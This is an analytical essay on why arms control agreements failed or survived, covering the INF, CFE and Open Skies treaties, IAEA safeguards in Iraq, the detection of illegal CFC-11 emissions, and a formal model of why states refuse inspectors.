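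China had a strong reason to stay outside the treaty. In 2017 the US commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would violate the INF Treaty if China were a member. Trump complained in October 2018 that "China is not included in the agreement". The day after the United States left the treaty, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place intermediate-range missiles in Asia.

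China had spent decades building missiles of the kind the treaty banned, so its growing force does not explain why the United States left in 2019 rather than earlier. The United States also demanded nothing of China in its 60-day ultimatum to Russia. If Russia had destroyed its missiles and the United States had left anyway, that would have been strong evidence that China was the reason, but Russia refused, so this explanation was never tested.

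The growth of missile forces outside the treaty may explain Russia's conduct better than America's, since Russia has more neighbours with such missiles, including China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. In 2007 Moscow and Washington jointly invited other countries to renounce them, but none with a large missile force accepted. China has no obvious reason to accept, because it would have to destroy most of its missile force while the United States kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Arbatov adds that other nuclear-armed states want Russia and the United States to cut first, since those two hold about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. But that argument concerns warheads, and China has more land-based missiles in the INF range than either of them.

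Hostility to arms control best fits the timing of the US withdrawal. John Bolton had argued publicly since 2011 that the United States should either bring other countries into the treaty or leave it. He became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the exit six months later. Before Bolton arrived, the administration was still trying to bring Russia back into compliance by sanctioning the companies that made the missile and researching an American equivalent. Krepon counts four arms control agreements that Trump abandoned.

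The refused offers give this explanation partial support. Russia suggested that each side take steps to reassure the other, but the Trump administration rejected any link between the 9M729 and the launchers in Romania. In January 2022 the Biden administration made a similar offer, to let Russia check that the bases in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawks if the United States could make similar checks at two Russian missile bases. Russia did not take up the offer before it invaded Ukraine the following month. A less hostile administration was willing to discuss mutual inspections, but its offer came too late to show whether they could have saved the treaty. President Biden did not try to revive the INF Treaty either, and in 2024 he agreed to send Germany missiles that the treaty would have banned.

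The United States probably would not have left the treaty without the violation, because it would have had little allied support and a much weaker legal case. But the violation was not enough on its own, since Obama faced the same one and stayed in the treaty. The change of administration best explains the timing of the exit, and China's missiles gave the treaty's opponents a military reason to leave.

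### Russia's moratorium and its end

After the United States left the treaty, Putin said that Russia would not deploy land-based intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did so there. NATO rejected his proposal for a shared moratorium because it believed Russia had already fielded the 9M729, which a freeze on new deployments would have left in place.

In November 2024 Russia fired another kind of intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. doc.surf's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* calls this a Russian withdrawal, but the treaty had ended six years earlier, and the moratorium was only a promise that Russia could drop without notice.

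The ministry cited American launchers sent to Denmark, the Philippines and Australia. The United States had taken its Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawks, to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there. It had sent launchers to Europe for exercises but had not yet based any missiles there permanently, so Russia acted before the deployment to Germany that had worried it most. In December 2025 Russia released video of Oreshnik missiles deployed in Belarus.

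On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon cancelled the deployment of American missiles to Germany before any had arrived, after Trump quarrelled with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the war in Iran, according to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). In 1987 Reagan had agreed to remove American missiles from Europe in exchange for the removal of Soviet ones. Trump cancelled the German deployment because of a dispute with an ally, so the United States gained no concession from Russia.

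European governments are now acquiring such missiles. Germany will buy Tomahawks and station them on its own territory, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) reports that the first delivery is due in 2031, two years later than planned, according to internal documents. Six European countries are also developing missiles with ranges above 2,000 kilometres. These are expected to be available in the mid-2030s, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Striking reversal*. Ukraine, once an active party to the INF Treaty, is building long-range missiles to use against Russia.

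### Talk of a replacement

After New START expired in February 2026, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko told Izvestia that Moscow was open to discussing the American missiles then planned for Germany, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. He presented the moratorium as proof of Russian restraint and did not mention the 9M729. Vice President JD Vance said around the same time that the two countries were discussing an updated version of New START, but New START limited only long-range weapons.

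A new treaty on intermediate-range missiles would be harder to negotiate than the INF Treaty because more states now have such missiles or plan to build them. A treaty between only the United States and Russia would leave out China and the European missiles that Russia may soon regard as its main concern. Each additional essential party would be another government that could end the treaty by leaving.

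Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for their first three-way summit. They promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their declaration did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty. China still wanted the United States and Russia to make large cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Xi did propose regular high-level meetings and a crisis communication channel for the three governments. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was neither ambitious nor binding.

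## How the treaties on conventional forces and Open Skies lost their purpose

The CFE Treaty's limits assumed a Europe split between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved on 1 July 1991, sixteen months before the treaty formally took effect. Members signed a revised text in 1999 but never brought it into force. Secret cheating did little to end the treaty.

### Equal ceilings for two alliances

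NATO and the Warsaw Pact had discussed cuts to their armies in central Europe for sixteen years without agreeing on any. The talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) opened in March 1989 and finished in twenty months. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks and artillery than NATO, whose planners feared a surprise attack through Germany. The treaty removed that lead by setting equal limits for both alliances.

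| Class of weapon | Each alliance | Any one state | Each alliance, innermost zone (active units) | Each alliance, flanks (active units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 7,500 | 4,700 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 11,250 | 5,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | no limit | no limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | no limit | no limit |

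Equal totals would not have stopped an alliance from massing all its permitted forces at the border, so the negotiators divided the map into zones. The innermost covered Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and two wider zones around it had higher ceilings. An alliance could use spare allowance from the innermost zone further back, but it could not move extra forces forward. A separate limit covered the flanks, which included Norway, part of Turkey and the Soviet military districts around Leningrad and the Caucasus. Norway and Turkey did not want forces withdrawn from Germany to reappear on their borders.

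Members had 40 months to remove all equipment above their limits. They could scrap a tank, use it for target practice, put it on display or convert it to civilian use, and they could not refuse inspectors who came to watch. Kühn, in *Institutional Resilience, Deterrence and the Transition to Zero Nuclear Weapons*, puts the total destroyed at about 70,000 pieces. Most of the cuts fell on Soviet forces, and NATO's changed little, according to the reference article *CFE Treaty*. Moscow avoided some cuts by moving about 57,000 pieces east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, before it signed. After protests, it promised in June 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 of them.

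### When states changed sides

Each alliance divided its ceiling among its members, and a state could normally raise its share only if another state in the same group lowered its own. The treaty listed the members of each group by name and had no rule for moving a state from one list to the other. If a state announced that it was changing groups, any party to the treaty could demand a conference, but the conference could only discuss the consequences.

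Members handled the first big change, the breakup of the Soviet Union, well. The eight successor states with territory in the treaty's area had to divide the Soviet allowance. They agreed on the shares at Tashkent on 15 May 1992, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023), and a conference in Oslo three weeks later settled their place in the treaty. Russia's share was 6,400 of the 13,150 tanks the Soviet Union had been allowed. All eight had a reason to cooperate, since the smaller states wanted a limit on Russia's army and Russia wanted to keep the limits on NATO's.

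NATO's enlargement was harder to accommodate. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland joined the alliance in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004, but all six still counted towards the eastern group's ceiling. Their shares came to 6,850 tanks, so NATO members together could lawfully hold 26,850, against Russia's 6,400, under a treaty meant to produce equality. NATO's actual holdings were far below its ceiling and falling, so the imbalance existed mostly on paper. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also joined NATO in 2004, had never been parties to the treaty, so the forces that allies could station there had no treaty limit.

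Russia also wanted relief from the flank limits. It exceeded them when they took effect in November 1995, during its war in Chechnya. Six months later the members agreed to shrink the flank zone and gave Russia until 1999 to comply. The US Senate approved this modest revision unanimously in May 1997, on condition that President Clinton also send it any agreement naming the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. Republicans hoped to defeat such an agreement.

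### The adapted treaty and the troops in Georgia and Moldova

The 30 members signed an adapted treaty on 19 November 1999 at the Istanbul summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum that includes both Russia and the NATO countries. The new treaty replaced the ceilings for the two alliances with a ceiling for each state, so a state could join an alliance without affecting the limits. A second set of ceilings covered all the ground equipment on a state's territory, whether its own or an ally's. The text in the Tractatenblad (2001), the Dutch government's treaty series, also opened membership to other OSCE states west of the Urals, so the Baltic states could have joined.

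At the same summit, Russia promised to cut its equipment in Georgia to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces by the end of 2000, and to close two of its four bases there by July 2001. These limits match the maximum that the 1990 treaty let an alliance deploy temporarily to one flank state. Russia also promised to remove its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova by the end of 2001 and all its troops by the end of 2002.

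Russia kept many of these promises. It withdrew the weapons from Moldova on time, and in November 2007 it handed over its last base in government-controlled Georgia. But it left more than a thousand soldiers in Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova, and a disputed presence at the Gudauta base in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified the adapted treaty, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia had met every commitment, and none of them ever ratified it.

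Kühn accepts that NATO's demand was consistent with the treaty, but argues that tying the treaty's future to a few hundred Russian troops created a political dead end. The 1990 treaty forbids a state from stationing forces on another member's territory without that member's agreement. Kühn gives less weight to the positions of Georgia and Moldova. All 30 signatories had to ratify the adapted treaty, so either country could block it, and neither wanted to ratify while uninvited Russian troops remained on its territory. Even if NATO had dropped its condition, the adapted treaty might not have entered into force.

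NATO took a gamble by insisting on a full Russian withdrawal before it would ratify the adapted treaty. To use invented values, if the adapted treaty was worth 4 to NATO and a full withdrawal was worth 8, ratifying without conditions would bring 4. Insisting would bring 12 if Russia gave way and nothing if it refused, so NATO should insist if it thought the chance of success was better than one in three. If a refusal would also wreck the original treaty, a loss of 6, the chance of success would have to be above 56 per cent. NATO governments may have underestimated the risk to the original treaty, because for most of them it had already achieved its main purpose.

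Russia called an extraordinary conference in June 2007, which ended without agreement. In July President Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation. The treaty has no clause on suspension, but Russia observed the 150-day notice period for withdrawal, and the decree took effect on 12 December. Russia's complaints included the six NATO members still in the eastern group, planned American bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and the unratified adapted treaty.

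Diplomats then discussed a step-by-step exchange of NATO ratifications for Russian withdrawals. In August 2008 Russia went to war with Georgia, recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent, and sent thousands more troops to both. This made the promises of 1999 impossible to keep. NATO members stopped sending Russia data on their forces in November 2011, and Russia left the treaty's consultative group in March 2015. Russia still claimed to respect the overall ceilings, but Kühn notes that nobody could verify this.

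Russia's formal withdrawal from the conventional forces treaty on 7 November 2023 therefore changed little in practice. Its foreign ministry said the treaty had become "history for Russia once and for all", according to Time. NATO members suspended the treaty in response, and the American suspension took effect a month later.

### How Open Skies worked

The Open Skies Treaty set no limits on weapons, so it had none that changes in military strength could make obsolete. President Eisenhower first proposed the idea to the Soviet Union in 1955, and President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies*, one aim was to help members check compliance with other agreements, including the CFE Treaty. The CFE Treaty's members never agreed on the aerial inspections it had provided for.

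Every member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. No state may use more than half of another's passive quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which has a passive quota of four, so no single country can fly over it more than twice a year. Members divide up the coming year's flights each autumn, and any one of them can block the decision.

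On an Open Skies flight, the observing state chooses the route, and officials from the observed state ride in the aircraft. Members certify the cameras and other sensors in advance and limit photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any other member can buy copies of the images, so a small state without satellites could study the same photographs of Russian bases as the United States and show them to its allies or public without revealing intelligence secrets.

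Members of the Open Skies Treaty had flown 836 missions by December 2011, according to the OSCE, and 1,500 by early October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). They averaged about 84 flights a year in the first period and 85 in the second, even though Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### Kaliningrad, the Georgian border and two exits

In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It argued that a long Polish flight that year had disrupted civilian air traffic. Kaliningrad is about 200 kilometres across, so an aircraft could still photograph much of it, but the treaty gave Russia no right to set a special limit for one region. The United States responded by shortening Russian flights over Hawaii and no longer allowing them to stop overnight at two air bases.

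The Georgian dispute arose after Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Under the Open Skies treaty, aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. Russia applied this rule to the two regions and closed a strip along its border with them. Nearly every other member considers both regions part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, so in their view Russia had no border with a non-member there. Georgia retaliated by refusing Russian flights over its territory.

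The dispute then spread to all the members, who could not agree on flight quotas for 2018, and regular flights stopped for the year. The one notable exception was in December, when the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine at its request after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels.

The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, without first warning Congress as US law required, and left six months later. The administration cited Russian violations and argued that satellites could supply the images faster and more cheaply, according to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. Sixteen former European military and defence officials asked it to reconsider. Aircraft can fly beneath clouds that block a satellite's cameras. They can also take thermal images, which satellites could not provide, according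 to TRT World's *Why is the Open Skies Treaty, the US just left, so important?*

The United States gained less by leaving Open Skies than by leaving the INF Treaty. Leaving the INF Treaty had freed it to build missiles, while leaving Open Skies only ended Russian flights over its territory and saved some money. The United States had flown 201 missions over Russia and Belarus since 2002, and it flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia's restrictions on flights breached the treaty but covered a small part of the country. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo offered to reconsider the withdrawal if Russia returned to full compliance, and Russia denied the accusations.

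Belgium, France, Italy and other European states said they would keep applying the Open Skies treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium reacts to US withdrawal from military observation treaty*. Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass images to the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get those promises and left on 18 December 2021, about ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

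The remaining members of the Open Skies Treaty still carry out observation flights. Germany planned one over Bosnia and Herzegovina for May 2026 with Croatian, French, Czech and Hungarian participants, according to Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*. Romania planned another for September with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*. These flights keep crews and aircraft in practice, but few of those governments have reason to fear Bosnia's army. The ten-kilometre rule now also applies along Russia's border, so members may not fly within ten kilometres of it, even on their own side.

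Ukraine had the strongest reason to stay in the Open Skies treaty. When members met to discuss an exit, its foreign ministry called the flights an important source of information for countering Russian aggression, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*. After Russia left, the flights could no longer gather that information over Russian territory.

### Whether arms control is available only when nobody needs it

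The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that arms control is paradoxical. States that might go to war need limits on each other's weapons but are too hostile to agree on any that matter, while states on good terms can agree easily but gain little by it. If Gray is right, the fate of these treaties needs no special explanation, because they came from a friendly period and could not outlast it.

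The origins of the CFE Treaty fit this argument well. Sixteen years of talks failed while the two alliances were hostile. In December 1988, before the successful talks began, Gorbachev announced that he would unilaterally withdraw large forces from Eastern Europe. According to *CFE Treaty*, the Soviet cuts would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been almost over.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, counts 37 European agreements on conventional forces since 1919 and classifies each period by whether governments were optimistic about the international order. Optimistic periods total about 34 years and include 29 of the agreements, while pessimistic periods total about 69 years. Agreements were therefore roughly seven times as frequent in optimistic periods.

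The comparison exaggerates the effect, for two reasons. Some of the 29 agreements were peace terms that victors imposed on defeated states, rather than terms negotiated between rivals. The classification also depends on judgement. Lippert counts the Cold War before 1987 as a pessimistic period, but rates the outlook behind two agreements from those years as optimistic.

Kühn counts differently and reaches nearly the opposite result. The United States and the Soviet Union joined eight milestone agreements between 1963 and 1991, about 0.3 a year. The friendlier years from 1992 to 2015 produced five, about 0.2 a year, and four of those extended or adapted older ones. Kühn's list is mostly nuclear, which probably explains the difference. Hostile governments can both want to avoid a nuclear war, but a cut in tanks usually helps one side more than the other. Even so, none of the eight agreements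 dates from the tense years between 1979 and 1987, so Kühn's count does not refute Gray. Miller, who supports arms control, also concedes that bad relations make it more important in theory and harder to achieve in practice.

Gray is less convincing when he argues that easy agreements are worthless. The CFE cuts were complete by the end of 1995 and could not be reversed. The Soviet army would have shrunk anyway because the economy was collapsing, but without the treaty it could have stored its tanks for later use. Russia has refitted large numbers of stored Soviet tanks for its war in Ukraine since 2022, and it could not refit those it had destroyed under the treaty. The treaty also gave the new states of the former Soviet Union agreed limits on their armies when they had few other rules between them, although Azerbaijan later exceeded its limits.

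Open Skies does not fit Gray's argument, because states agreed on it when relations were good and were still using it when relations were bad. It took effect only in 2002, after little more than trial flights in the 1990s, and its members flew as often after Russia seized Crimea as before. But the United States and Russia, the two members that most needed to watch each other, had both left before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

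### How disputes spread between agreements

Kühn describes a "cascade of disaffection", which starts when a state has a complaint that others ignore, such as Russia's complaint about the adapted treaty. The state criticises the rules in public, then demands renegotiation, then stops following some of the rules, and finally cooperation collapses. This sequence closely fits the CFE Treaty from 1999 to 2007. It is less clear that NATO ignored Russia, since NATO repeatedly stated its condition for ratifying.

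European agreements also depended on each other. Open Skies was supposed to help check the CFE limits, so it lost one of its uses when those limits no longer applied to Russia. The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments to exchange military information, survived both treaties for a time, but Russia stopped cooperating with it in March 2023, according to Time. The OSCE warned as early as 2012 that shrinking armies, tighter budgets and less fear of large-scale attack were undermining both treaties.

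The number of Open Skies flights is evidence against a strong version of the cascade, in which the decay of one treaty quickly brings down another. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, and Open Skies flights continued at the same pace for another twelve years, except in 2018. But the CFE Treaty's decay removed some of the reasons to defend Open Skies, so when an American administration hostile to arms control wanted to leave, few people in Washington could stop it.

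### Why members could not repair the treaties

Any agreement that counts weapons by alliance, or defines its zones by existing borders, will need revising when the alliances or borders change. If every member must approve the revision, any of them can withhold approval to win a concession on something else. NATO members did this over Georgia and Moldova, and US senators did it over the ABM Treaty. Georgia and Russia did much the same with the yearly Open Skies quotas. The Montreal Protocol avoids the problem for chemicals already on its list, because a two-thirds majority can change the timetable for everyone, but few governments would let a majority vote decide the size of their armies.

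Lippert's list suggests the alternative of attaching limits to a place. The agreements on Svalbard (1920), the Åland islands (1921) and the Turkish straits (1936) are all still in force. The Åland islands, which belong to Finland, remain demilitarised although Finland joined NATO in 2023. The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 instead limited the size of rival fleets, and all three ended decades ago.

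Numerical arms limits can survive a change of borders if the members want to keep them. A 1996 agreement between Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and what was then Yugoslavia caps the same five classes of weapon as the CFE Treaty, in fixed proportions between the parties. When Montenegro separated from Serbia in 2006, the parties agreed how to divide the old allowance between the two, and the agreement remains in force. Like the Soviet successor states in 1992, all the governments wanted to keep the limits, and none made its consent depend on another dispute.

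## What inspection and monitoring bodies achieved

Russia left both the CFE and Open Skies treaties, even though they let members study one another's armies more closely than rivals usually can. The Montreal Protocol has kept every member without sending inspectors.

### Who checks and who judges

| Treaty | Who checks | Where and how often | Who judges the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic | Observers from the consultative parties | Any station at any time; about one tour a year | Nobody formally; reports go to the consultative meeting |
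| NPT | IAEA inspectors | Mainly declared nuclear sites; thousands of checks a year | The IAEA's 35-member board, which can report to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Each government reports on itself | Yearly figures; no inspections | A committee of ten members, then all members |
| ABM | Each side's satellites | Continuously, from outside the country | A joint commission of the two sides |
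| INF | American and Soviet inspectors, and satellites | Declared missile sites, until 2001 | A joint commission |
| CFE | Teams from member states | Declared military sites, by yearly quota | A consultative group, by consensus |
| Open Skies | Aircraft of member states | Whole territories, by yearly quota | A consultative commission, by consensus |

Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the two sides of the ABM Treaty relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. American and Soviet officials discussed their doubts privately at the Standing Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year. In the 1970s the Americans complained there that Soviet engineers were testing an air-defence radar against long-range missiles in flight, and the tests stopped.

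The INF Treaty went much further. Inspectors first visited every declared site, 133 on the Soviet side and 31 on the American, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). They watched each side destroy its missiles and could return at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Up to 30 inspectors from each country lived beside a former missile plant in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and monitored what left the gates. Over thirteen years the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors 540.

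The INF Treaty's inspections had limits. The treaty made no provision for counting or dismantling nuclear warheads, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. West Germany and several Soviet allies destroyed their own similar missiles without INF inspectors. All inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the negotiators had planned in 1987, although the ban itself had no end date. Both governments called this a success. An American team stayed at Votkinsk under START I, according to the Arms Control Association, but Russia did not use its matching right to keep a team in the United States.

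CFE members sent one another detailed lists of their equipment every year. Once the cuts were complete, each had to accept a number of inspections a year equal to 15 per cent of its declared units and depots. Inspectors could also ask to search other areas, but the host could refuse.

IAEA inspectors leave cameras and seals in place between visits. They carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

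Members of the Montreal Protocol report each year what they produced, imported and exported. If a member exceeds its limit or fails to report, the implementation committee asks why and usually negotiates a plan for it to comply. The full membership can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the member's trading rights.

The ABM and INF treaties make the best comparison because the same two governments negotiated both. The INF Treaty had the most intrusive inspections either government had yet accepted, but it lasted less than two years longer than the ABM Treaty. Its last 18 years came after inspections had ended. If inspection helped the INF Treaty last, the effect was too small to distinguish from the effects of other differences between the two treaties.

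### Detecting a breach, agreeing on it and responding

Inspectors or satellites may miss a breach. If they find one, the accused government may deny it, with nobody able to overrule the denial. Even when the facts are settled, the other members may not act, or their response may not restore compliance.

| Case | Did anyone detect it? | Did the parties agree it was a breach? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
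| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM) | Yes, in 1983 | Yes, in 1989 | The Soviet Union dismantled it |
| 9M729 missile (INF) | Yes | No | The United States left |
| Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova (CFE) | Yes, they were in plain view | No, Russia rejected the link to the treaty | NATO withheld ratification and Russia stopped complying |
| Flight restrictions (Open Skies) | Yes | No | Retaliation, then two exits |
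| Iraq's secret programme (NPT) | Not until 1991 | Yes, in 1991 | UN inspectors dismantled it |
| North Korea's plutonium (NPT) | Yes, in 1992 | The IAEA's board did, in 1993 | No UN sanctions until 2006 |
| CFC-11 (Montreal) | Yes, by scientists | No formal finding | Emissions fell |

Only Iraq escaped detection for long enough to threaten the purpose of its treaty. In the ABM, INF, CFE and Open Skies cases, any failure came after detection, and the United States left the ABM Treaty without alleging a breach. The Antarctic Treaty has hardly been tested, because no government has shown that another broke the ban on military activity.

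The four arms control treaties that failed all left the parties to judge compliance themselves by agreement, so an accused state could veto any finding against it. The IAEA's board can decide by vote, as it has against both North Korea and Iran. But it cannot impose sanctions, so its findings go to the Security Council, where five states have vetoes. Leklem and Maheshwari add that states tend not to invoke challenge inspections, in which one member demands a check on another, when the suspect is backed by a great power.

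The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, blames American officials, who it says are "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because they want to protect the negotiating process. The INF case gives this some support, since the United States took until 2017 to name the Russian missile in public. The Krasnoyarsk case counts against it, because the United States was patient and got the radar removed while Gorbachev still wanted other agreements. In 2019 the United States acted forcefully, but Russia kept its missiles. Accusing a violator sooner therefore helps only if the accuser has something the violator wants.

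Retaliating in kind is the easiest response for most governments, and it tends to spread the damage. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to one by the other. Open Skies members also retaliated in kind in peacetime, responding to closed airspace by closing their own.

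### What safeguards missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They found the declared material in order. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraqi engineers built calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used the method in the 1940s and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it.

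After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a single bomb from its highly enriched reactor fuel, which was under safeguards. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped this work.

The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June, a team acting on intelligence from governments found trucks carrying parts of calutrons, which enrich uranium, away from a military site. Guards fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors photographed the trucks. In July the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state.

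Nuclear inspectors were required to check that declared material stayed where it should, and they did so. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although governments discovered or abandoned all the weapons programmes concerned before any produced a bomb. Iraq's near success in building one persuaded policymakers to strengthen the system.

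The main result was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to laboratories that can identify microscopic particles of enriched uranium.

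Baker finds no known major failures of safeguards with the Additional Protocol. The same holds for the INF and START verification systems and for the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. This is a good record, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because it leaves out any failure that nobody has discovered. The Additional Protocol is also voluntary, and a government planning a secret nuclear plant has a strong reason to refuse it. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

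### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and by then members were reporting almost no production anywhere. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions without visiting a factory. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys one part in 52 each year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 46,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have added 54,000 tonnes.

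In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016. The rise of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, suggested unreported new production, probably in eastern Asia.

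A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced part of the increase. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma record bursts of pollution carried on the wind. By modelling where the air had come from, the team calculated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the rise mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That rise accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the rest, because few stations elsewhere were close enough to likely sources.

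The protocol's own procedure had not detected the CFC-11 production because its implementation committee works from figures that governments submit, and China had reported none. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies but reported only a few tens of tonnes of illegal CFC-11, far less than the atmospheric data implied. That November, the protocol's members adopted a decision that expressed concern without naming China, and they never formally found China in breach.

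Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had nonetheless fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. In a companion study, Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the rise.

Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably explain much of the fall, but Park's team found that emissions of related chemicals, which factories release while making CFC-11, had fallen one or two years earlier. Production may therefore have begun to drop before the first paper appeared. China also had little at stake, because legal substitutes existed and the users were small firms rather than a strategic industry. A similar violation involving a weapon would have been harder to correct.

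The delay also caused harm. About five years passed between the first extra emissions and the first public report. Park's team estimated that foam made with illegal gas had left up to 112,000 additional tonnes of CFC-11 in eastern China, which will leak out over decades.

### Why states refuse inspectors

The monitoring stations could reveal China's emissions without revealing anything else about China, but an inspector inside a military base sees more than the weapon being inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to win a war or an arms race.

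In their model, one state can arm in secret. The other can reward it for not doing so, by making concessions in a dispute, or can attack or arm in return. A deal that relies only on spies and satellites is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A year's attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G*. The factor δ is how much next year counts compared with this one. The left side is what a cheating state risks losing. *S* is the most the other state can offer, which equals everything the two would otherwise waste on arms or war, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

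Suppose, with made-up numbers, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The temptation to cheat is then 3.5. If satellites detect 20 per cent of attempts, the most a cheat can lose is about 2.5, so no deal works. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 50 per cent, that loss rises to about 5 and a deal becomes possible. The monitoring state would have to offer at least 7.1 of the 10, keeping at most 2.9 for itself. But if the inspectors also learn where the air defences are, and this makes an attack worth 4 more, the monitoring state would do better to attack. The other state can foresee this and refuse the inspectors.

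Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that they estimate account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

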